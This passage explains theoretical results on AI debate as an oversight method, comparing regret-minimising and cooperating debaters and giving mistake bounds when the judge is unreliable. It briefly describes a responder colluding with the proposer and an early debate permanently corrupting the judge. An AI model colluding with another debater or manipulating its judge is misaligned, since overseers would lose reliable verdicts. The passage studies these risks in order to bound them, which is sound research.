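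A round counts as irrefutable if the proposer gives the right answer with arguments that no reply could defeat. The responder is bound to lose such rounds, so its regret excludes them. Exactly one debater loses each round, and the proposer is never wrong in an irrefutable round. The number of wrong answers is therefore at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

Minimising losses gives no such protection. A responder can always face a sequence of irrefutable rounds, so every strategy, including helping the proposer, has the same worst-case loss. In one example, a proposer and a responder that helps it are wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, while debaters that minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes in total. But low worst-case regret isn't always possible. In another example, regret-minimising opponents can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most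 one mistake.

These results assume a fixed judge. Lechner and colleagues also allow the judge w wrong verdicts and show that, for some kinds of judge, every learner makes on the order of wd mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes the best deterministic cooperating debaters would make in the worst case with a reliable judge. With d = 10 and w = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants. A comparable bound for ordinary online learning is about 140 mistakes.

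An early debate that permanently changed the judge could make w grow with the number of rounds. If it made 1% of later verdicts wrong, the same formula would give mistakes in about a tenth of all rounds, however long training continued. Lechner and colleagues prove an upper limit of 16wd expected mistakes for cooperating debaters, but here that would be 1.6 mistakes per round, which is more than is possible.
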